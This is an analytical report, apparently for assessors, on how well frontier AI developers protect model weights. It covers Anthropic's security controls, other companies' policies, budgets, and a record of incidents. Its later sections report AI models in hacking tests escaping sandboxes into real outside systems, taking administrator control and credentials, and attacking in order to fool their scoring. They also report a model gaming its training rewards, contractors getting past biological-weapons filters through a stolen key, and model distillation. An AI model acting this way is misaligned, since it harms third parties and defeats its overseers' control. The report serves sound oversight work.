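|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing bandwidth | The rate, and which connections have a limit |
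| A second employee approves access to the weights | Who can override this; Anthropic redacted part of the entry |
| Staff devices run only pre-approved software | Whether servers follow the same rule |
| Hardware keys for logging in | What happens when somebody loses one |
| Only approved company devices can log in to systems with weights | How the cloud providers' own technicians fit in |
| Technical blocks on storing weights outside the security perimeter | How many copies exist inside it |
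| Privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour | What an intruder could do in an hour |
| Barriers between more and less sensitive networks | Which connections remain |
| Central monitoring with automated alerts | Which systems send no logs, and how fast anyone responds |
| Sensitive operations work only from approved network locations | What stops an intruder who has taken over an approved machine |

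The asset is clearly the weights of models under ASL-3. This excludes algorithmic insights, customer data, and older or smaller models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic keeps under a lower level.

The list's weak point is coverage, because it has no numbers apart from the hourly login and the second approver. Anthropic does give such numbers elsewhere in the same report, where it says that an AI supervisor checks at least 10 per cent of the edits and commands its coding agent makes, for more than 90 per cent of employees. Outsiders can judge whether that figure is too low, but they can't judge the coverage of "network segmentation" because the list gives no figure for it.

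The evidence comes from Anthropic itself, and some of its wording is cautious. The company says it has "attempted to broadly align" its programme with well-known security standards, but does not say that it meets them. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy required plans for independent tests by expert attackers and for checks on a sample of the controls, but the findings were to go to management.

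Comparing lists from different years raises further questions. In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans for ASL-3 security. The 2026 list repeats several items, including approval by more than one person and the ban on unapproved software, but omits others, including fake model weights planted as bait, sweeps of the offices for listening devices, and research tools that give no direct access to the weights. The 2026 list covers only notable controls, so Anthropic may well have all of these. The research tools are the ones to ask about first, because RAND's benchmark for SL3 depends on such interfaces.

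The next report came out on 14 August 2026 and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). According to a cybersecurity blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report's appendix has the same ten controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Any given control is therefore more likely than not to have a limitation that the company has documented.

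Secrecy about weak spots is reasonable, but Anthropic marked only one redaction in the February version of the list. The increase since then could mean that Anthropic found more limitations or that it described them more fully for its own staff. An outside reviewer who read the full version in confidence could quickly determine which. Anthropic has committed to commissioning such a review only in certain cases, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that can request one for the August report had not done so.

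According to the blogger's commentary, sophisticated insiders and states with novel chains of zero-days remain out of scope. Anthropic says that neither it nor any other frontier developer can currently stop them. Anthropic knows its own defences, so its claim about itself deserves more trust than its claim about rivals, which is an informed guess because it can't see inside their networks.

It also expects the problem to get worse, for three reasons. New computing capacity is coming online at providers whose security varies. Models are improving faster than the defences around them. And as Anthropic makes its models harder to misuse or imitate through its public services, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

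Anthropic would now face only mild consequences if one of the ten controls turned out not to work. Under version 3.4, it must either keep to the practices it describes in a risk report or disclose noteworthy departures, generally in a later report, and these reports appear every three to six months. An outside firm checks about once a year, but only whether the company followed its procedures. Employees can report violations, and the board hears about serious ones that the company has confirmed, but the company doesn't have to tell the public.

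An assessor who requires SL4 can get a definite answer without an audit, because Anthropic puts the relevant attackers out of scope and so does not claim to meet that level. The answer for SL3 is nearly as clear, because of the insiders. Close reading cannot establish whether the ten controls would stop a well-organised criminal gang.

### The other developers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework serve a similar purpose to Anthropic's policy. The table describes the 2025 versions. Any later version replaces them, so an assessor should check the date before holding a company to the wording.

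| Developer and version | Stated security target | How far it binds the company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A "High" standard made up of types of control, including layered defences, restricted access and independent audits; no RAND level | Self-imposed; OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and must announce it |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | RAND levels, from SL2 for help with weapons to SL4 for automated AI research | Self-imposed; Google DeepMind presents the levels as recommendations for the whole field |
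| Meta, February 2025 | Access for a small group, with protection against hacking and theft | Self-imposed; for the most dangerous models, only as far as is feasible and commercially practical |
| xAI, August 2025 | Enough security to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical model information | Self-imposed; xAI words it as something it has already done |

Google DeepMind's targets are the easiest to compare with a required level because RAND describes what each one involves. xAI names an attacker, which makes its claim testable in principle, but doesn't mention states there. OpenAI lists the kinds of control it wants but not the attackers they should stop, so an auditor could confirm every item and still not know whether the controls would stop a criminal gang. Meta's standard is the hardest to fail because Meta decides what is commercially practical.

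Four of these five developers also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that issued a brief on foundational security practices in 2024. The brief can help an assessor see what companies regard as normal, but it is not evidence that any particular member follows those practices.

### How much credit candour deserves

Anthropic's disclosures have earned it both praise and suspicion. The argument for praise is that specific claims can be shown to be false. If a privileged account stays logged in for three hours, Anthropic's statement about hourly logins is false, and any employee who notices can say so. Admissions of weakness are also valuable, because a company has little to gain from falsely telling customers and investors that a foreign state could steal its main product. An assessor can therefore usually accept such an admission without checking it.

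Mowshowitz was sceptical of the risk reports but changed his mind after reading the August one, because Anthropic had revealed alarming things that it did not have to disclose. His praise was conditional on the company not having silently left out the worst, which nobody outside the company can confirm. Admitting faults makes the rest of a document look more trustworthy, and the company chose which faults to admit.

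A company can also rewrite a policy that only it enforces. Mowshowitz now expects that if a frontier developer's model crosses a risk threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way around it. Anthropic's board has to approve changes to its policy, and the company publishes them no later than the day they take effect. This makes it hard to revise the policy quietly, but it doesn't give outsiders a say in the changes. According to the essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments in the 2026 rewrite, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous.

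Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky explains that one original aim of such policies, developed with the AI evaluation group METR in 2023, was to make a company's staff hurry to build certain protections by barring the company from training a model until those protections existed. Karnofsky argues that some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work in practice, and that ambitious public goals will motivate staff better than rigid rules written years in advance.

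This argument has some merit. The ASL-3 footnote, for example, was a detailed rule that Anthropic rewrote just as it began to matter. But a forcing function needs a consequence for failure, and Anthropic faces only some embarrassment if it misses a goal. Under the 2025 version, failure could at least have stopped the company from training its next model.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI, an AI governance institute, cautiously agree with Karnofsky. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. They value the transparency of the roadmap and risk reports, but note that both still rely largely on self-reporting. They also worry that other developers will treat the rewrite as permission to weaken their own promises. They think whether the change does good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how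 its competitors respond.

A missed security goal would test the new system better than the goals Anthropic has reported meeting so far. The company archives goals both when it completes them and when it significantly modifies them, so a reader who keeps dated copies of the roadmap could see whether Anthropic recorded a missed goal as a failure or changed the goal.

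## Judging whether security gets enough money, staff and time

A developer can publish demanding security goals but assign too few people to meet them. An engineer who spends a month tightening access rules can't spend that time building a product or training a model. So besides reading the company's statements, an assessor can ask what it gave up for security.

### What would measure priority

The obvious measure is the share of spending and staff that goes to security, but the result depends on what the assessor compares security with. Frontier developers spend so much on computing power that security will be a tiny share of total costs, however well the company funds it. Research budgets also vary too much between companies to be a fair basis for comparison. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure*, a news article from June 2026, says that Google spends up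 to 15 per cent of its revenue on research and development, and Anthropic a far higher share. If both companies spent 1 per cent of revenue on security, the ratio of security to research spending would be much lower at Anthropic.

Headcount is easier to interpret because RAND's SL3 benchmark sets a minimum, which for a large company is 5 per cent of staff working on security. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, a short online item, put Anthropic at roughly 5,000 people in mid-2026, so its minimum would be about 250. The assessor should also ask who counts as security staff, since a company could include the people who close abusive customer accounts, whose work does not protect the weights from theft.

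Another measure is whether the security chief can stop a launch or a training run. The assessor could ask for a list of every launch and run that the chief delayed in the past two years, and every time somebody overruled the chief. An empty list could mean that nothing needed stopping, or that the chief knew an objection would fail. Power over training matters more than power over launches, because a thief can steal a model before it launches.

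The time a company takes to fix known flaws is easy to measure, but it can make the company look more secure than it is. Suppose a team repairs 95 of 100 flaws within a week and leaves the other five open for a year. Its median repair time is under a week, but an intruder needs only one of the five. The assessor should ask how old the oldest serious flaws are, and which ones managers closed by formally accepting the risk instead of fixing them.

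The most informative measure is whether a company delays the launch or the security work when it can't finish both on time. Many companies keep a log of exceptions, which records each time a team shipped something without meeting a security requirement, who approved it and when the exception expires. A long list of expired exceptions would suggest that the company usually puts the launch date ahead of security.

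Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, is the best-documented public evidence on these points. It is the company's own assurance, and it covers some measures more thoroughly than others.

| Measure | What Anthropic disclosed in the post | What an assessor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Share of spending | Nothing | The security budget, and its growth compared with spending on computing |
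| Share of staff | About 150 product engineers moved temporarily | The permanent security headcount, and how many researchers moved |
| Security chief's power | The security team directed an effort that displaced other work | Whether the chief can stop a launch or training run without the chief executive's consent |
| Time to fix known flaws | Most teams met their targets by early summer | Repair times, and what happened to the other teams |
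| What gives way | Most new product features, and some researchers' time | Whether the training of any major model slowed down |

Job advertisements, which outsiders sometimes use to fill such gaps, are a poor substitute. Twenty open security posts could mean that a team is growing, that its members are leaving, or that nobody suitable will take the jobs.

### Anthropic's reallocation of staff in April 2026

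In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team directed the whole company towards strengthening its defences. Anthropic says this took precedence over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from pretraining and reinforcement learning, two stages of model training, to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

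The company says it acted because its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Employees were running autonomous AI agents on a scale unsuited to traditional access controls and monitoring. New infrastructure was also appearing faster than a security operation of fixed capacity could handle.

Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless a specific exception allows it. It made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating, which makes it harder for an intruder in one service to pose as another. It also retired old configurations, hardened the isolated environments where its workloads run, and extended its monitoring of individual machines.

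On a favourable reading, security at Anthropic can override product work. The effort began almost four months before the company disclosed in July that its models had broken into real systems during tests, so it was not a response to that disclosure. If the 150 engineers stayed for two to three months on average, which is a guess from the dates, the effort took 25 to 38 years of engineering work away from the company's products during a period of fierce competition.

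The same facts also show that Anthropic's defences had fallen behind. Anthropic set its clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, so some of them must not have done so before. In February it had listed limits on outgoing bandwidth and barriers between networks among its notable controls. Both may well have existed, since a cluster can limit bandwidth without blocking traffic by default, but nobody could have inferred the weakness from that list.

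The timing supports this less flattering reading. Anthropic says that in February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. So a version of the weights existed more than a month before the company-wide effort began. Anthropic may not have known then how capable the model would become, but a spy inside the network could have waited until that was clear.

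A similar backlog had built up in training, for the same reason. By spring the company was producing reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which a model practises, faster than its systems could vet them. It froze changes to them for about a month from April and flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of those in use. Some of these had stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. These checks concern how a model behaves and do not prevent theft.

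Both readings can be true. Anthropic's security team had the authority to redirect the company, and needed it because the gap had grown so large. What happened after the engineers returned to their usual work matters more for judging the company now. A temporary surge can clear a backlog, but the gap will reopen if the permanent team stays the same size while the infrastructure keeps growing. The effort also overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside organisations run on Anthropic's models.

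The case is weaker evidence about capability work than the headline number makes it seem. The 150 people came from product teams and made up about 3 per cent of the company, by Mentat's figure. Anthropic does not say how many researchers moved or whether any training run finished later as a result. It has shown that security can delay a new feature, but delaying a new model would be a bigger sacrifice for a frontier developer.

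### Pauses in training, and evidence from other developers

After the July 2026 incidents, Anthropic paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks while it built a tool to detect and block dangerous actions. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI had already halted some of its own reinforcement learning. Both companies accepted some delay to capability work, but they did so after their models had taken unauthorised actions. The pauses are therefore evidence of how they respond to incidents rather than how they prevent them.

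Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had earlier said it wouldn't have to pause if people followed its safety guardrails. Either somebody had not followed them, or they were weaker than the company thought. An assessor should give little weight to a developer's forecast of how it will behave under pressure, even when the developer turns out to be more cautious than it predicted, as Anthropic did here.

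On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay, but news accounts differ on what the company is delaying. *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a delay to training of at least six weeks, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release.

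If Anthropic delays only the release of a model, a thief can still take the finished weights from its servers. Postponing training prevents this because there are no new weights to steal. It also sets the company back more, because rivals keep improving their models in the meantime, so it would be much stronger evidence that security can take priority over capability work.

According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), researchers will use the delay to develop new protections, and Amodei may extend it if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January. The outlet links the delay to safeguards against unauthorised hacking, so some of the work may aim to prevent the model from harming other people's systems and do little to protect Anthropic's model weights. It is also unclear from the announcement whether Anthropic's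 security chief could have imposed the delay over Amodei's objection.

OpenAI said in September 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Directors can use this power only if somebody tells them about a problem, and the power covers releases, so it doesn't establish who can stop a training run.

Former OpenAI staff have given less reassuring accounts, though all are now old. Jan Leike, who had co-led the company's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted OpenAI to put much more of its effort into several kinds of preparation, including security. In September 2024 William Saunders, a former member of its technical staff, told a US Senate subcommittee that for long periods hundreds of engineers could have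 bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4.

Saunders' testimony is more useful because it describes a specific weakness an auditor could look for. A company where an insider had that much access would fall below SL3. But both men were describing a smaller company more than two years ago, and neither account shows what OpenAI spends or whom it gives access to today. They give an assessor a reason to ask when OpenAI closed the gap Saunders described and how it knows that nobody used it.

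Google DeepMind's security resources are also hard to judge because it belongs to a much larger company. In August 2021, Google pledged to spend more than $10 billion on cybersecurity over five years, a period that has now ended. That sum covered Google's cloud services, the software supply chain and much else, but an assessor needs to know how much goes to protecting Google DeepMind's models. Meta's company-wide figures would have the same problem because they would also cover its social networks. The request to xAI should be just as narrow, covering the staff who guard the model weights and the systems that hold them.

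### Neuberger's argument

In December 2026, Anne Neuberger, who has run intelligence operations for the US National Security Agency and served as a deputy national security adviser, argued for higher spending on cybersecurity at AI companies because their current spending does not match what they say about the risks (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, citing the *Financial Times*). She added that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Her remarks appeared alongside reports that outside reviews had rated OpenAI and Anthropic as vulnerable to state hackers.

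In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others signed an open letter on the growing danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks (Sabin, 2026, *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*). The signatories asked other organisations to make cyber defence a leadership priority (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence treated as a leadership*). Their own leaders' decisions are a fair test of whether the signatories follow this advice.

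Anthropic went further in October. In the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reported another warning, that the models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the list doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks each one is. The second warning is still relevant to Neuberger's point, because Anthropic partly chooses how fast it develops its models.

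Anthropic, at least, could not plausibly blame inadequate security on a lack of money. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) calculates from the filing that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion on hand, and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. A security programme costing $1 billion would use less than 1 per cent of the cash. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing downplays Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to make it look like a normal company. If so, Anthropic is giving investors a different account from the one it gives safety-minded readers, and an assessor should compare the two.

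In response to the *Financial Times* report, Anthropic disputed the ratings, saying the reviewers had no access to its internal systems. That addresses the quality of the reviews but not the argument about spending. In its August risk report, Anthropic says it is investing heavily to stop the attackers it now puts out of scope, but "heavily" could mean $50 million or $5 billion. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to Faisal.

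Neuberger's argument, as reported, has no figures either. It is an informed judgement from someone who knows how states steal secrets, but money may be the wrong measure. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, described to the same newspaper what better protection would involve. In Mehta's summary, the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict what employees can reach, which could slow the development of their models. A company with $131 billion can easily buy the equipment, but losing researchers' time may hurt it far more, and no security budget would include that loss.

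### Why a company may rationally spend too little

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two accounting professors at the University of Maryland, published a simple model of security spending in 2002. It treats security as an investment whose returns shrink as the company spends more. Without any spending, the chance of a breach is v. After the company spends z, the chance falls to v/(αz + 1), where α measures how much protection each unit of money buys. A breach costs L. The company wants to minimise the total of its spending and its expected loss:

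- Total cost: z + vL/(αz + 1)
- Extra spending stops paying for itself when αvL/(αz + 1)² = 1
- Best spend: z = (√(αvL) − 1)/α

In a hypothetical example, v is 10 per cent and α is 0.01 per $1 million, so the first $100 million halves the chance of a breach. If the developer would lose $10 billion, then with L in millions of dollars, αvL is 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10, and the best spend is (√10 − 1)/0.01, or about $216 million. If society as a whole, including the developer, would lose $100 billion, αvL is 100 and the best spend is (10 − 1)/0.01, or $900 million.

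| | No spending | Best for the company: $216 million | Best for society: $900 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach | 10% | 3.2% | 1% |
| Expected total cost to the company | $1 billion | $0.53 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected total cost to society | $10 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.9 billion |

As the company's row shows, the outcome can be bad even if nobody is careless. Spending $900 million would leave the company exactly as well off as spending nothing, and almost half a billion dollars worse off than spending $216 million. A finance director who refused to spend more than $216 million would be doing the job properly, but the refusal would cost society about $1.5 billion.

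The model also complicates Neuberger's argument, because it shows that a security budget can look small beside the risk without being too low. Under this formula, the best budget is never more than a quarter of the expected loss, and above a certain point the fraction falls as the loss grows. In this example, even the best budget for society is only 9 per cent of the $10 billion expected loss. The stronger criticism is that the company counts only its own share of the loss.

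This problem gets worse against strong attackers, because protection against them costs more. If α is ten times smaller, so that halving the chance of a breach costs $1 billion, the company's best spend is zero, while society's rises to about $2.2 billion. In this example, the company would rationally do nothing about the kind of attacker that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop, which supports the proposals for public funding or compulsory standards at those levels.

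Real developers spend money defending against such attackers, for several reasons the model leaves out. The main one is that a developer wants to keep its lead. If a thief could give the stolen AI model to a competitor, the private loss might be $50 billion instead of $10 billion, and with the original α the company would spend about $607 million. Self-interest would then close more than half of the gap. But the wish to stay ahead also discourages security measures that slow research. A company that fears rivals more than thieves will put its schedule ahead of a measure that would set research back six weeks.

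A developer's own loss may also be smaller than it looks. A developer that never discovers a theft loses no customers over it. One that causes a catastrophe cannot pay more than it owns, so the victims bear the rest. Insurers could normally offset some of this by charging careless companies higher premiums, but Nolan reports that Anthropic has warned that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

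Company law weakly encourages Anthropic to spend more on security than its own potential losses would justify. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. When the directors set the security budget, they may therefore consider some of the harm that a security failure would cause to society, but the law does not specify how much. After the share sale, the co-founders will also control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters put to stockholders, so other investors will find it equally hard to force a cut or an increase in the security budget.

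The formula also assumes one breach, a fixed chance of attack and security that improves smoothly with spending. In practice, attackers try harder as an AI model becomes more valuable, and a half-built isolated network may give no protection. Nobody has reliable values for v or α, so a company can't use the formula to set its security budget.

An assessor can still ask what probability of theft and size of loss the developer used to set its security budget, and who would bear that loss. A developer that warns the public of catastrophe but counts only its own market value as the loss has left out everyone else's losses.

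## Weighing the record of security incidents

Budgets and staff numbers show what a developer puts into security, while incidents are evidence of how well its defences work. Outsiders hear only about the incidents that somebody noticed and made public, so in addition to the damage, an assessor needs to know who found the problem, how long it had lasted, and whether anyone besides the developer has confirmed the account. The table sorts the main public cases by what failed, and none of them is a known theft of a frontier model's weights.

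| What failed | Who found it | How long it lasted | What the intruder or model reached | Who has confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network defences: OpenAI's internal messaging, 2023 | Not public | Not public | Staff discussions of OpenAI's technology | People who spoke to the press |
| A supplier's defences: Mixpanel, which held OpenAI customer data, November 2025 | Mixpanel | Not public | Names, email addresses and rough locations of customers | Mixpanel and OpenAI |
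| Publishing controls: Anthropic, March 2026 | Outside researchers | Not public | Unreleased announcements; source code of a product | Anthropic |
| Control over suppliers' staff: Anthropic, April 2026 | An outsider who tipped off Anthropic | Several weeks | Use of restricted models | Anthropic alone |
| Containment and escalation: OpenAI's tests, May to July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Eight weeks from the first warning sign to containment | Hugging Face's production systems; parts of OpenAI's research systems | Hugging Face; METR and Redwood Research for one week of it |
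| Containment at an outside tester: Anthropic's models, from January 2026 | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to seven months before Anthropic noticed | Systems of several organisations | Anthropic; METR agreed to investigate |
| Containment at the same tester: Meta's model, disclosed August 2026 | Not public | Not public | An unnamed company's internal systems | Meta and the tester |
| Limits on a test with internet access: UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | The institute | Four days of testing | Real people and organisations online | The institute |

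### Intrusions and accidental leaks

According to attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about the company's technology. The public learned of it from *The New York Times* in July 2024, more than a year after OpenAI's executives had told staff. OpenAI has changed too much since then for the break-in to be good evidence about its present defences, but the delay still shows that a developer can know about an intrusion and not announce it.

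The Mixpanel breach exposed data about OpenAI's customers. Mixpanel analysed how people used OpenAI's website for software developers, and an attacker copied some of its records. OpenAI said that the attacker got no conversations, passwords or keys, and it stopped using Mixpanel. Nobody broke into OpenAI's own network, so the case is almost irrelevant to the security of model weights.

Anthropic had two accidental leaks in March 2026, neither involving an attacker. A misconfigured content management system exposed information about Mythos Preview before its planned announcement, and later that month the company published source code for Claude Code, its coding tool. attacksurfaceai treats these leaks, together with the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April, as signs of a low baseline of security at Anthropic, but also rates frontier developers as roughly equivalent to SL3. Both judgements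 could be right, since a company can protect its model weights well even if its web server is poorly secured. The leaks are more worrying for algorithmic insights than for weights, because those insights are stored in ordinary code and documents.

### The contractors' key

Developers pay outside firms to write, compare and correct model answers for use in training. These data-labelling contractors need access to models, including some that are not yet on general release.

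In April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic about misuse of this access. According to The Next Web's account of the August risk report, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at its vendors had exploited a flaw in a platform for collecting their work. They used the flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets a program send requests to a model. With the key they could use models outside their assigned tasks, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then offering only to selected organisations. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

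Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The company says nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks.

Anthropic's 90-minute response was good, but it took up less than half a per cent of the two weeks for which Mythos Preview was exposed. For the rest of that time, Anthropic didn't know anything was wrong, and it found out from an outside tip. An assessor should give the company high marks for response and low marks for detection, and should ask how long the key would have kept working without the tip.

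It is less clear what the contractors did with their access. Anthropic reviewed the logs and considers the added risk of biological weapons low. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees, but worries far more that somebody used the key to copy the model by collecting its answers. A program that sent one request every five seconds for two weeks would collect about 240,000 answers. An auditor could largely settle whether someone copied the model by counting the requests in the logs.

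There may also have been a second incident. Jungco (2026) reported on 22 April, in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, that Anthropic was investigating a claim that an unauthorised group had reached Mythos Preview through a vendor's environment. attacksurfaceai dates that access to the day Anthropic launched its limited release. The month, the model and the route all match the contractor case, but the public accounts don't establish that the two are the same incident, and Anthropic could easily clarify whether they are.

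The same feedback platforms had a longer-running fault. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters against biological weapons did not run on any of their traffic, about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later had one of its models search the old transcripts. Of the 1,197 it flagged, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

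That is reasonably reassuring about the harm done, but less so about Anthropic's knowledge of its own systems, because its February risk report did not include these platforms as a source of risk. Close reading could not have revealed the gap, since Anthropic's staff had missed it when writing the report. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that it has other, similar problems it hasn't found.

### Copying a model through mass queries

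Distillation means training an imitation of a model on that model's answers, which requires no break-in. Anthropic calls it a distillation attack when someone does it systematically, without permission, and by getting around controls such as regional restrictions. According to the cybersecurity blogger's commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company considers an attack successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them makes the imitation measurably better at coding, hacking or biology tasks.

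Known campaigns have been far larger than that minimum. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could exceed. A single account may therefore look normal, so the company has to find the pattern across accounts.

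Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September threat report, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes seven kinds of misuse, including distillation. Only one case, which was a distillation case, involved the company's strongest models, and all the others involved its weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The report also describes criminals who stole AI access keys from companies they had breached and used one for about three weeks. Someone who used a stolen key for distillation would look like a paying customer.

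Anthropic itself detected these campaigns, counted the exchanges and named the culprits, and it has a commercial reason to object to imitators. Its counts are minimums because they leave out anyone it didn't catch.

Anthropic's main defence is to make its model's answers less useful for training other models. Customers see a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original text, and a smaller model paraphrases the main model's remarks between steps of a task. Anthropic tested this by training other models on its own transcripts. With the defences on, those models improved clearly less at coding and hacking, while the results for biology were mixed. The company describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone who tries to get around them.

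An assessor should treat distillation, which is training a model to imitate another model's outputs, separately from intrusions. Successful distillation doesn't show that anyone could steal the weights, and the imitation is usually weaker than the original. But distillation does matter when a developer's security case depends on preventing others from getting a dangerous capability, because the imitation lacks the developer's safeguards.

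### The tests that reached real systems

Developers measure how well a model can hack by giving it practice targets inside a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from outside systems. They switch off many of the model's safeguards so the test shows its full ability. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute each disclosed that models had acted against real outside systems during such tests.

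Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was the first to make one of these cases public. On 16 July, it said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected an intrusion by an autonomous AI system but did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own models had carried out the intrusion.

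OpenAI has since published a technical report with a dated account of the warning signs:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff or tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw AI agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | Did not bring the significance of this to the leaders of incident response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
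| 5 July | A shared software store had failed; responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | Closed the flaws it had found and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | Stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents reached the internet again on 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier weeks as a failure both to notice signs and to act on them. An assessor can learn more from the failure to act. The monitoring tool worked on 27 June, and the people who received the alert understood which test had caused it. They still advised that the test need not stop, and a better tool would probably not have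 changed that advice.

No alarm at OpenAI led to the discovery of the attack on Hugging Face, either. Separate activity inside OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered the 19 July alert. Agents there had gained administrator control of a computing cluster and obtained credentials for services including the one that stores the company's secrets. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data. An assessment of how well model weights were protected would need to establish what those credentials could have opened, since a human intruder with the same access might have looked for the weights.

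The evidence for this case is unusually good, because Hugging Face, the victim, wrote its own account. OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the models' behaviour. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the two groups wrote 91 pages based on about 1,300 transcripts. They found that the models attacked mainly to learn how a test's automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. This corrected a common account that the models attacked to steal the test's answers, which they could already produce.

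However, OpenAI limited that review to 7–13 July. The missed warnings of May and June, which reflect worst on its management, are therefore known mostly from OpenAI's own account. Forlini also points out that OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the models.

### Anthropic's search through old records

Anthropic found its cases only because it looked for them after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Two of the organisations had not noticed the access, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*.

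Willison (2026) quotes the company's count of six harmful runs among the 141,006 it reviewed. Events this rare are hard to find with spot checks. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of finding at least one of the six.

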